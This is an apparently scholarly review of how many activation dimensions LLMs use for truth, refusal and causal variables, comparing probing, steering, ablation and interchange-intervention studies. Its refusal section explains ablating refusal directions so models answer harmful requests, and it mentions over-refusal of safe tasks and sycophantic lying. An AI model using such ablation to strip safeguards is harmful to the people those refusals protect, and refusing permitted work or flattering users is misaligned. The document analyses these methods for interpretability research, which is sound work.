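*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studied the same four kinds of statement in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14 of 28, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements was −0.415. If the two directions are equally long, this implies that $t_P$ accounts for about 2.4 times as much variance as $t_G$.

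Vicidomini then paired true and false statements of the same polarity, using pairs from both polarities, and ran a singular value decomposition on the differences between their activations. At layer 15, the first component had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$. Vicidomini calls it the polarity direction, but the subtraction cancels the presence of "not" because both statements in a pair share it or lack it. The component encodes whether the claim without "not" is true. Using only this component as "the truth direction" would misclassify most statements of one polarity.

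In this model, $t_P$ still dominates just past the halfway point, whereas $t_G$ had already overtaken it by that point in the larger Llama model. The transition may happen later in small models, or never finish, but two models are too few to tell.

### One component against a full probe

Using only affirmative statements, Vicidomini argues that truth is one-dimensional for facts the model knows. The statements come in pairs, one true and one false, that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The table compares the AUROC at layer 16 of the first component of the differences within pairs, a classifier on the first two components, and a linear probe on the full activations.

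| Statements | Pairs | First component | First two components | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.795 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.841 |

CounterFact contains many obscure facts, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. The first component did far better than chance on the well-known facts. When Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs and repeated the analysis, including the choice of layer, the average AUROC was 0.588.

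Vicidomini interprets the gap between the first component and the full probe as truth-related information outside a single dimension. But the full probe is also a single direction. The gap therefore compares two directions, the one with the most variance and the one that best predicts the label, and doesn't measure the number of dimensions.

Mixing datasets can widen the gap even when truth is one-dimensional. Suppose truth shifts every activation along the same axis, so that a true statement scores +1 and a false one −1, but one dataset adds 2 to the score and the other subtracts 2. A false statement from the higher dataset then scores 1, and a true one from the lower dataset scores −1. Across all combinations, a random true statement outscores a random false one three times in four, so the AUROC is 0.75. If another direction encodes which dataset a statement comes from, a full probe can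 subtract the offset and reach 1.

Cho and colleagues tested different numbers of dimensions for a related concept, whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is correct. They ranked directions by how strongly each varies with the label, then trained a probe on the first *k*. Across 11 models, AUROC was highest with two to eight dimensions, but only 0.02 to 0.07 higher than with one. If a loss of up to 0.05 is acceptable, one dimension would be enough for nine of the models and two would be enough for the other two.

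The extra directions probably help the probe correct for noise. Cho and colleagues found that classifying an answer by the nearer of the two class means worked about as well as a trained probe, which suggests that correct and incorrect answers differ mainly by a shift along one direction. In the five models they tested, interchange interventions worked best with one to five dimensions. The intrinsic dimension of the activations was 8 to 12 at the best layer, but that estimate doesn't use the labels and counts all variation between the answers.

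### The final full stop

All of Vicidomini's sentences end with a full stop, and the activation is taken at that position. Removing the full stop makes the answer itself, such as *star* or *planet*, the last token. Across six models, this reduced the average gap between the first component and the full probe from 0.094 to 0.016, and in one model the gap was exactly zero. Truth then appears to be one-dimensional in every model.

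Vicidomini attributes this to the identity of the answer word. Before the first layer, an activation contains only the embedding of its own token. If both sentences end in a full stop, their final embeddings are identical and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the average AUROC was 0.534, so the words alone gave a little information about the label.

But an AUROC of 0.534 is barely above chance, so the words' identity may not be the whole explanation. Schouten and Bloem compared the answer token with the full stop by classifying statements with one principal component of the differences at a time. For statements about cities, the first component was 99 percent accurate at the answer token. At the full stop it was 51 percent accurate, while the second component was 97 percent accurate. For statements comparing numbers, the first component was 100 percent accurate at the answer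 token, but at the full stop accuracy reached 94 percent only with the fourth component.

A single direction thus separates true from false almost perfectly at either position. At the answer token, the pairs also differ most along this direction, while at the full stop other differences are larger. Someone who added components until the classifier worked would report one, two or four dimensions, although one component provides nearly all of the separation each time.

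It isn't obvious which token position is better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise the usual reliance on the last token, because a model may not carry the information that far. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the claim is complete at "Latvia". Leaving out the full stop moves the measurement to that point, but the measurement then also includes the word itself.

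The wording around a statement also affects the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, this gave a truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the added text. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, but when they kept the question and left out "Answer", the direction was close to the one found without any added text. The direction seems to depend more on what the model is about to do at the measured position than on the punctuation mark.

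### True, false and neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third class of statements, whose truth or falsity the model could not have learned because they contain invented names ("The city of Staakess is located in Marbate"). For each of 16 models, they trained one probe to separate true statements from the rest and another to separate false statements from the rest. If truth were a single axis, the two probes would point in opposite directions. The effective rank of the pair, a soft count of dimensions like the participation ratio, was 1.73 with a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) and 1.93 with their own method.

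Two directions can't have an effective rank above 2, so these numbers only show how far the directions are from being opposites. Under a common definition based on the entropy of the singular values, 1.73 corresponds to an angle of about 145 degrees and 1.93 to about 120 degrees. Three equally distinct classes would produce an angle of 120 degrees, like the lines from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. If the "neither" statements lay halfway between the true and false ones, the angle would be 180 degrees.

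The second dimension therefore comes at least partly from the third class. It might represent a state of not knowing or just unfamiliar names, which only the "neither" statements contain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method also has to distinguish the tokens that complete a claim from the earlier ones. This gives the probes for true and false something in common, which probably helps explain why the method returns the higher rank.

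### What the counts have in common

| Study | Statements | Position and layer | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicidomini | Affirmative, well known | Full stop, layer 16 of 28 | 1 | Leading components that help to separate true from false |
| Bürger and colleagues | Affirmative and negated | Full stop, layer 12 of 32 | 2 | Shared truth directions, with polarity subtracted |
| Schouten and Bloem | Affirmative and negated | Layer 16 of 32 | 3 | The same, with polarity included |
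| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | True, false and invented | Last token or all tokens, best layer | 1.73 or 1.93 | Effective rank of two probe directions |
| Cho and colleagues | Correct and incorrect answers | Last token, best layer | 2 to 8 | Subspace size with the highest probe score |

These numbers are compatible. In every study, one direction captures most of the difference between true and false when the statements are of one kind, and a new distinction in the data tends to add a direction. The number of classes often limits the number of directions too. Bürger and colleagues' result is the most surprising, because their datasets allowed many more dimensions than they found.

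### What the model knows or what the data mix

Vicidomini gives two possible reasons why the gap between the first component and the full probe varies. One is that truth spreads over more dimensions when the model hasn't learned the facts. The other is that different kinds of statement have different truth directions, so no single direction works for a mixture of them.

The evidence for the first is weak. The gap is 0.051 for the well-known facts and 0.062 for CounterFact, a difference of 0.011. With only 45 pairs of well-known facts, the standard error of the first component's AUROC is about 0.03, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

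Vicidomini also compared 14 models on CounterFact, measuring what share of 200 facts each could complete correctly, and reports that the gap shrinks with knowledge within each family of models. The numbers don't consistently show this:

| Model | Facts known | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.062 |
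| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.051 |
| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.144 |
| Granite 3B | 34% | 0.150 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.007 |

The gap shrinks as factual knowledge increases in the Llama models but grows slightly in the Granite models. The instruction-tuned Gemma model scores slightly lower than the original on this measure of factual knowledge, yet its gap almost disappears.

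Knowledge probably does affect how strong the truth signal is. In experiments on a toy model, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) found that networks first memorise individual facts and only later learn to separate true from false linearly. But if the signal along a single truth direction weakens towards the noise level, the first component tilts away from that direction and the gap can widen, even though the number of dimensions hasn't changed.

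Mixing CounterFact with TruthfulQA raises the gap to 0.203, a much larger effect. But the comparison doesn't include a full probe on TruthfulQA alone, so some of the gap may come from that dataset rather than from the mixing. Some may also come from an offset between the datasets, as in the example above.

Better evidence comes from experiments that vary the task but keep the required knowledge the same. Poulis and colleagues' factual tasks all use the locations of cities. A probe trained on single facts generalised well to negated facts and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but not to statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. A lack of knowledge about cities therefore can't explain why the direction changed.

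*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tested a wider range of statements in Llama-3.3-70B, including definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others, but had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data worked well on all of it. So one direction is enough to detect falsehood even in very mixed data, if the training data are mixed too.

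Ying and colleagues then looked for further directions by repeatedly training a probe, removing its direction and training another. They first removed five directions trained on all the data, then several shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally four for each domain. The directions for single domains predicted truth well in their own domain but were close to chance in the others. This shows that mixed data contain extra directions related to truth, and it does so more directly than the gap does.

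The number of extra directions is still unknown. Ying and colleagues chose how many to remove at each stage. Removing a classifier's direction can also leave redundant evidence behind, as it did for gender in the biographies, so five accurate probes in a row don't show that the model needs five dimensions.

Comparing directions by their angle requires similar caution. Cho and colleagues found a cosine of 0.08 between the correctness directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinated answers. But two directions can have a small cosine because they differ in ways that hardly affect classification. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity explained 56 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while a version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary explained 98 percent. The TruthfulQA probes scored below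 chance on HaluEval, at 0.18 to 0.47, which is stronger evidence than the small cosine that the two datasets differ.

Some domain-specific directions may also represent something narrower than truth. A direction that works only for the locations of cities might encode whether a city and a country match, which coincides with truth in that dataset. Ying and colleagues' steering experiment in Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the model uses some of these narrower directions. On factual questions, steering along the domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for the correct answer by an average of 0.05 in log-probability, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did worse because it also includes variation related to sycophancy.

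Mixed data are the better-supported explanation for the extra dimensions, though knowledge may also contribute. To test knowledge separately, a researcher could take statements about a single relation, sort them by whether one model knows the fact, and match the two groups for signal strength. If not knowing the facts adds dimensions, the unknown group should still need more dimensions than the known group.

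## Saturation of steering and ablation effects for refusal

Probes show which directions separate true statements from false ones, but not how many directions a model needs to produce a given behaviour. Refusal is convenient for studying this because a model's output usually shows whether it has declined a request. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal. Adding it makes a model decline harmless requests, and ablating it makes the model stop declining harmful ones. Later studies disagree about whether one direction is enough.

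### Steering dimensionality

Wang and colleagues call a behaviour *t*-dimensionally steerable if control improves as the subspace grows to *t* dimensions and levels off after that, under both additive steering and ablation. Their score is the share of answers in which the intervention worked and the text still made sense. If *M*(*r*) is 1 when answer *r* shows the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, and *Q*(*r*) is 1 when the answer is coherent and 0 when it isn't, the scores over *n* answers are

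$$S_{\mathrm{add}}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(r_i)\,Q(r_i), \qquad S_{\mathrm{abl}}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - M(r_i)\big)\,Q(r_i)$$

An incoherent answer counts as a failure for both steering and ablation. This matters most for ablation, because a string of repeated words contains no refusal and would otherwise count as a success.

Additive steering tests sufficiency and ablation tests necessity, so their curves can level off at different values of *k*. If they do, *t* is the larger value, because both curves must have leveled off.

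Additive steering is more likely than ablation to improve steadily as dimensions are added. With principal components or singular vectors, each larger subspace contains the smaller ones, so a researcher can set the new dimension's coefficient to zero and do no worse. Ablation has no coefficients to adjust and removes every dimension of the subspace whether or not this helps, so a larger subspace can do more damage.

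### Refusal from safety training and refusal on instruction

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions. They built the subspaces from 200 contrast differences in three ways: principal component analysis, singular value decomposition without centring, and k-means clustering, which sorts the differences into *k* groups and averages each group. With one group, k-means gives the average of all the differences.

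Each test sampled three answers to each of 50 requests, and another language model judged them. A score near 50 percent therefore has a standard error of 4 to 7 points, depending on how much the three answers to a request resemble each other. The experiment can detect large jumps between values of *k* but not small gains.

For refusal triggered by safety training, steering with one direction was nearly as good as steering with five at making both models refuse harmless requests, and ablating one was enough to suppress their refusals of harmful requests. But in Qwen, ablating three or more dimensions made answers less coherent, so the evidence that the effect of ablation saturates in that model comes mainly from comparing one dimension with two.

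All three constructions worked in Qwen, but only k-means and singular value decomposition worked in Llama. Principal components probably failed there because centring removes the average difference, which is the direction that works. Wang and colleagues conclude that several distinct directions give comparable control. The success of principal components in Qwen is better evidence for this than the Llama result, which is weak evidence because the first singular vector points almost the same way as the average difference when the average is large compared with the scatter.

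By contrast, when the models were instructed to refuse every request, no subspace reliably controlled refusal, even with five dimensions. In Llama, the k-means score levelled off at about three dimensions, but ablation remained ineffective. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also made many answers incoherent. The subspaces built for safety refusal had little effect on refusal by instruction, so the two kinds of refusal seem to depend on different directions.

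This doesn't show that refusal on instruction needs more than five dimensions, because a different five might have worked. Wang and colleagues built these subspaces from activations at the end of completed answers. A direction that separates a completed refusal from a completed helpful answer may not be one that leads the model to refuse. The instruction also stays in the prompt, so the model can attend to it again before every new token.

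*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports another case in which the number of dimensions seems to depend on context. It compares refusals of harmful requests with over-refusals, in which a model declines a safe task such as translating a sentence about a dangerous subject. Steering against one direction reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but had less effect on over-refusals. Explaining 80 percent of the variance also took more principal components for over-refusals. Some of those components probably encode the task, because the prompts came from several tasks and the activations in the middle layers cluster mainly by task.

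Safety refusal may take up so few dimensions because of how companies train models to refuse. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this using the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. For a matrix that records the first token of each refusal in the training data, the stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token, and 4 if four openings are equally common. In a model with about a billion parameters, when the openings were more varied, the activations had a higher stable rank and ablating one direction had a weaker effect. If this holds for larger models, refusal's single dimension is partly a result of repetitive training data.

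### Plateaus at poor control

A curve can level off because the subspace already contains everything relevant, or because the added dimensions contain nothing relevant. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a plateau at a low level. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of a subspace for moral content in OLMo-3 between matched requests, a form of interchange intervention. The table shows how much of a full swap's effect on the model's tendency to refuse and on its moral judgement each subspace reproduced.

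| Dimensions | Refusal | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The refusal curve is flat from three dimensions onwards, but about three quarters of the effect lies outside the subspace. A single direction for harmfulness reproduced 0.33 of the effect, at least as much as all 16 moral dimensions. The plateau therefore shows that moral dimensions beyond the third add nothing to refusal, but it does not show that refusal has three dimensions. With only 42 pairs of requests, the intervals are wide (0.13 to 0.41 for refusal at 16 dimensions).

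In an extreme case, the curve might never rise. Suppose a model refuses whenever any one of ten separate signals is strong, and a harmful request activates all ten. Ablating one, two, three or five of them leaves the refusal rate unchanged, so the ablation score is zero at every tested *k*. This flat line satisfies both conditions for *t* = 1, even though suppressing refusal would require ablating ten dimensions. Saturation is evidence of sufficiency only if the curve levels off at a high score. Wang and colleagues require "reliable" control for this reason, but they don't set a minimum score.

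### Coherence as a constraint

Counting incoherent answers as failures prevents one mistake but makes the curve harder to interpret. In the invented numbers below, coherence and refusal are independent, so the score is the product of the two rates.

| Dimensions ablated | Answers without a refusal | Coherent answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 96% | 50% | 48% |

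Each added dimension suppresses more refusals, but the loss of coherence lowers the score after the first, so control appears to saturate at one dimension and then get worse when judged by the score alone. The score can also hide a real plateau, because if suppression levels off at two dimensions while coherence keeps falling, the score still declines.

Wang and colleagues plot incoherence separately for this reason and mark in grey the subspace sizes at which ablation damages Qwen's answers. Excluding incoherent answers from the calculation wouldn't solve the problem, because the coherent answers may be the ones the intervention affected least.

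Steering other traits can cause the same problem. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), coherence dropped sharply as the rank and strength of steering increased. In one full-rank run, the coherence score fell by 90 points, and the output was mostly words like "just" and "it" in random order. The score for the intended traits fell too, by about 10 points. Beyond some *k*, an experiment measures how much damage the model can tolerate, so the largest useful *k* may be smaller than the number of dimensions that carry the behaviour.

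### Cones of working directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked a different question. Instead of looking for the smallest subspace that controls refusal, they looked for the largest region in which every direction does. They call such a region a concept cone. It consists of all the mixtures of *N* perpendicular basis vectors with no negative weights:

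$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \text{ not all zero}$$

In two dimensions, this is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. The weights can't be negative because reversing an arrow would reverse its effect on refusal.

Every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had refusal cones with up to five dimensions. To test each cone, 256 directions were sampled from it. The typical direction suppressed refusal, but the weakest ones became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, so not every direction in a five-dimensional cone works well. In the smallest Gemma model, performance dropped markedly at five dimensions. Inducing refusal was easier, and most directions could do it even in the larger cones.

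*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu et al., 2025) applied the same idea to the truth of simple statements. The table shows how often, in percent, ablating a direction from the cone changed a correct answer to a wrong one, averaged over sampled directions.

| Dimensions of the cone | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
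| 2 | 100 | 100 | 45.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 100 | 67.2 | 100 | 98.6 |
| 4 | 43.1 | 98.6 | 78.9 | 100 | 91.2 |
| 5 | 27.1 | 97.3 | 65.3 | 100 | 100 |

For Qwen 7B, one direction is enough to change every answer, but there is also a five-dimensional cone in which each direction does the same. The smaller models seem to support smaller cones. The uneven results for Qwen 3B suggest that the search sometimes missed better cones, since a four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional ones. Yu and colleagues restricted the answers to "Yes" and "No", so this score could not reflect incoherent text, although they measured side effects on other tasks separately.

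### How many work and how many are needed

A large cone can exist even if the model uses only one dimension. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's position along one direction *w* exceeds a threshold, and *w* is an equal mixture of five perpendicular directions:

$$w = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4 + b_5}{\sqrt{5}}$$

Each of the five directions has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with *w*. Any mixture of them with no negative weights has a cosine of at least 1/√5, so adding enough of it pushes the activation over the threshold. Every direction in this five-dimensional cone therefore induces refusal, even though refusal depends only on the activation's component along *w*.

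The directions at the edges of the cone need √5, or about 2.2, times as much steering strength as *w*. In a cone with *N* dimensions, they need √*N* times as much. Strong steering eventually makes the text incoherent, so this would limit how many dimensions the cone can have. It also fits Wollschläger and colleagues' observation that the basis vectors, which lie at the edges, tend to stop working first.

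The example explains additive steering better than ablation. The activation's position along *w* is the sum of the five directions' contributions, so ablating one direction removes a fifth of it on average. The model would still refuse unless the activation was already close to the threshold. Successful ablation with each of five perpendicular directions is therefore harder to reconcile with a single dimension than successful steering is.

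Part of the explanation is that perpendicular directions can affect each other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found a working direction perpendicular to the usual one, which is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They then searched for directions that pass a stricter test, in which ablating one barely changes how strongly the other appears in any layer they checked.

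Several directions passed, and each suppressed refusal more than a random vector did, though directions found later had smaller effects. In the smallest Gemma model, ablating more of these directions together suppressed more refusals, and ablating four or more suppressed more than ablating the usual direction alone. This is reasonable evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. The number of directions needed also depends on which ones a researcher chooses, since one well-chosen direction did almost as much as four weaker ones.

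Counting the directions that work thus gives a maximum number of dimensions, while counting the directions that are needed gives a minimum, so counts of five and one can both be correct for the same model.

A difference in angle doesn't by itself show that a behaviour needs more dimensions. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) reports an effective intervention far from the usual refusal direction, but cautions that any two directions chosen independently in 3,584 dimensions are close to perpendicular. Their cosine is typically about 0.02. Showing that one direction is insufficient would require restricting the intervention to that direction and measuring how much control is lost.

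In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular, but steering along any of them raised the refusal rate to between 92 and 100 percent. The refusals differed mainly in wording, with some directions producing expressions of confusion and others producing warnings about harm or legality. One dimension is therefore enough to control whether the model refuses, but controlling how it refuses would take more.

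These rates are so close to 100 percent that they could hide differences in strength. The model also refused at least 93 percent of benign requests, so the steering didn't make it better at recognising harm. An exception was the direction for incomplete questions in another model, Qwen-7B, where steering left the refusal rate at its starting value of 50 percent.

Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. After Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests in categories unrelated to safety. A single direction estimated from all eleven kinds of refusal affected more refusals than any direction estimated from one kind. As with truth, one direction can cover a varied behaviour much better if the data used to estimate it are equally varied.

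### More directions in larger models

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) found that larger models needed more directions ablated to suppress refusal. In the Qwen 3 family, ablating one direction suppressed many refusals in the smaller models but few in the larger ones, where ablating more directions kept suppressing more refusals. Ablating five directions still left most refusals in place in the largest model, so the experiment doesn't establish how many that model needs.

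Model size may not be the cause, because Wollschläger and colleagues' single directions were at least as effective in the largest Qwen 2.5 model as in the smaller ones, and that model has about as many parameters as the largest in Winninger's study. The Qwen 3 models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might give them more opportunities to arrive at a refusal. The two studies also used different data and judges.

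Winninger ranked the directions by eigenvalues that reflect how strongly a classifier's prediction depends on each one. These eigenvalues did not match how much the directions changed the model's behaviour, so an elbow in their scree plot would be a poor way to choose *k*. Similarly, Reblitz-Richardson found that the first dimension of the moral subspace held the most variance but had almost no effect on refusal.

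The later directions mattered for ablation but barely for additive steering. Adding the second induced some refusals before the output became incoherent, and adding the others had little or no effect. Winninger doesn't rule out an implementation error, but backup signals would produce the same pattern. If any one of several signals can trigger a refusal, adding one is enough to induce it, but suppressing it requires removing them all. Additive steering would then undercount the dimensions. In the days-of-the-week example, ablation was the misleading test because ablating one dimension caused most of the damage.

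The definition of success also affects the curve. Wang and colleagues count any coherent answer that doesn't refuse as a success, while Winninger requires the answer to contain harmful information. A model that agrees to a request but gives useless advice succeeds only under the first definition. Winninger's two automated judges agreed 84 percent of the time, so a difference of a few points between three dimensions and five may be due more to the choice of judge than to the model's behavior.

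### Random directions

Ablating any direction might disrupt a model enough to reduce its refusals, so researchers also ablate random directions as a control. In the two largest models Winninger tested, ablating up to ten random directions left the refusal rate unchanged. In the smallest, it raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 22 to 45 percent. For that model, the baseline for the chosen directions should therefore be the result of ablating the same number of random ones, not the unmodified model.

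Random directions can be too weak a control, as they were for the gender word pairs. Five random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain about 0.1 percent of the variance on average, so ablating them usually changes the activation very little. A stricter control draws random directions that follow the spread of the model's activations. Reblitz-Richardson found that this control can change the conclusion. In GPT-OSS-20B, adding text that argued for answering a request shifted the activations along the refusal direction, but it shifted them just as far along about one in five of these random directions.

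Additive steering experiments need random vectors of the same length as the chosen one as a control, because a large enough vector in any direction can change the output. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, adding a direction for harmfulness reversed 23 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's moral judgements. In a repeat with vectors of matched length and a random control, the harmfulness direction reversed none.

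## Subspace size learned from interchange interventions on facts and pronouns

In most of the refusal experiments, researchers first found directions by comparing activations and then tested what those directions did. Distributed alignment search (DAS) combines the two steps by training a subspace so that interchange interventions on it change the model's output in a predicted way.

### Distributed alignment search

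The method starts from a hypothesis about how the model reaches its answer. To complete "Paris is in the country of", a model might first look up the city's country and then write it down. The country is then a causal variable, an intermediate value that would change the answer predictably if someone changed it. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a rank *k*, and repeats these steps for many pairs of inputs:

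1. Run the model on a base, such as "Paris is in the country of", and on a source, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record both activations.
2. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix *R*, which describes the same points using new perpendicular axes.
3. Replace the first *k* rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the model finish its run on the base.
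5. Compare the answer with the one the hypothesis predicts, "Japan", and adjust *R* by gradient descent to make that answer more likely.

The model's own weights stay fixed. After training, the first *k* rotated axes span the concept subspace.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the model's answer after the swap matches the prediction. Here are four invented results for the country variable:

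| City in the base | City in the source | Predicted answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Tokyo | Japan | Japan |
| Toronto | Cairo | Egypt | Egypt |
| Madrid | Lima | Peru | Spain |
| Rome | Delhi | India | India |

The IIA is 3/4. The answer "Spain" is correct for Madrid, but it counts as a failure because the swap should have changed the country to Peru.

### Results for a rank set by hand

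As with the probes for parts of speech, the researcher must set *k* by hand and repeat the training for each value. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, which introduced DAS, did this for small networks that receive two pairs of objects and decide whether the pairs either both match or both differ. The two causal variables were whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair does. In a layer with 16 dimensions, the IIA was 0.88 with one dimension per variable, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight (0.5 is chance).

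Counting labels would give each of these yes-or-no variables one dimension. A 5-point tolerance gives each two, and requiring a perfect score gives each eight, which makes the two subspaces together fill the whole layer. The scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training data, so the last three points may come from closer fitting rather than from dimensions the network needs.

A large *k* can also mean that the subspace holds more information than the variable. The paper's second experiment used a version of BERT trained to decide whether one sentence implies another when they differ by a single word, such as *taxi* and *car*. Subspaces of 64 to 256 dimensions reached an IIA of 1.00 for whether the first word implies the second. But a second rotation, trained inside those subspaces, found the identity of the first word with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. The subspaces stored the two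 words, and later layers could work out the relation from them, so we can infer little about the relation's dimension from their size. In the networks that compared pairs, the same test gave results at chance.

### A boundary that training can move

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, point out that a layer with 1,024 dimensions would in principle require a separate run for every *k* from 1 to 1,024. Researchers try only a few values in practice, and may miss the right one. Their method, Boundless DAS, replaces the whole number *k* with a boundary *b* that can take any value, and swaps the coordinates near the boundary only partly. Near the upper edge of the subspace, rotated coordinate *i* takes a share of its value from the source that is approximately

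$$m_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b-i)/\beta}}$$

and takes the rest from the base. The temperature β sets how gradual the edge is. With *b* = 400 and β = 50, coordinate 350 takes 73 percent of its value from the source and coordinate 450 takes 27 percent. Moving *b* slightly changes all these shares slightly, so gradient descent can tell whether a larger or smaller subspace would improve the answers. During training, β falls towards zero. At β = 0.1, coordinate 399 comes almost entirely from the source and coordinate 401 almost entirely from the base. For the final test, the researcher rounds every share to 0 or 1, and the number of ones is the rank.

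Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions per activation. They prompted it to answer "Yes" only if a price fell between two limits, and it was right 85 percent of the time. A hypothesis with one variable, whether the price is above the lower limit, reached an IIA of 0.90. Adding a variable for the upper limit lowered the IIA to 0.86. Two other hypotheses, that the model computes the midpoint of the range or that it stores the range as a unit, reached only 0.70 and 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation.

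In the successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10 percent of the activation, or roughly 205 to 410 dimensions, which is a lot for a yes-or-no variable. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed stable while the subspace shrank, so most of the original dimensions were unnecessary. But this doesn't show that the final size is the smallest that works, because the training objective penalises only errors in the answers, not extra dimensions. If it did penalise extra dimensions, the learned size would depend on the weight of the penalty, much as the size of a probe's subspace depends on the tolerance. To find the minimum, a researcher would still have to retrain at smaller fixed sizes.

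### Three influences on a pronoun

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used Boundless DAS on a harder problem. In a typical test item, a technician goes by *they*, a customer then goes by *she*, and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. The study considers three causal variables:

- Group binding is the pronoun that the text gives to the technician, here *they*.
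- Recency is the last pronoun mentioned, here *she*.
- Stereotype is the pronoun that the model associates with the occupation, perhaps *he*.

Trinley and colleagues built three datasets of 14,400 items each. In each dataset, two of the variables predict the same pronoun for the source and the third predicts a different one, which should isolate the third. They searched every second layer for the best place to intervene, then trained the subspaces on each dataset. The table gives the IIA for each variable on the dataset meant to isolate it. Guessing among three pronouns would give an IIA of about 0.33.

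| Model | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Boundless DAS produces a size for each of these subspaces, but Trinley and colleagues don't report any of them, so readers can't tell whether recency in Llama-3.1-8B takes three dimensions or three hundred. This serious omission also makes the accuracies harder to interpret, since an IIA of 0.80 is more impressive for a subspace of five dimensions than for one that covers half the activation.

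The highest score for stereotype is also weak evidence that the subspace carries the stereotype, and it provides little information about the subspace's rank. Trinley and colleagues identified each model's stereotypes by asking it for a pronoun without any context, and Qwen2.5-7B chose *he* for all 60 occupations except *nurse*. An intervention that always makes the model answer *he* would therefore be right for 59 of the 60 occupations, regardless of the source input.

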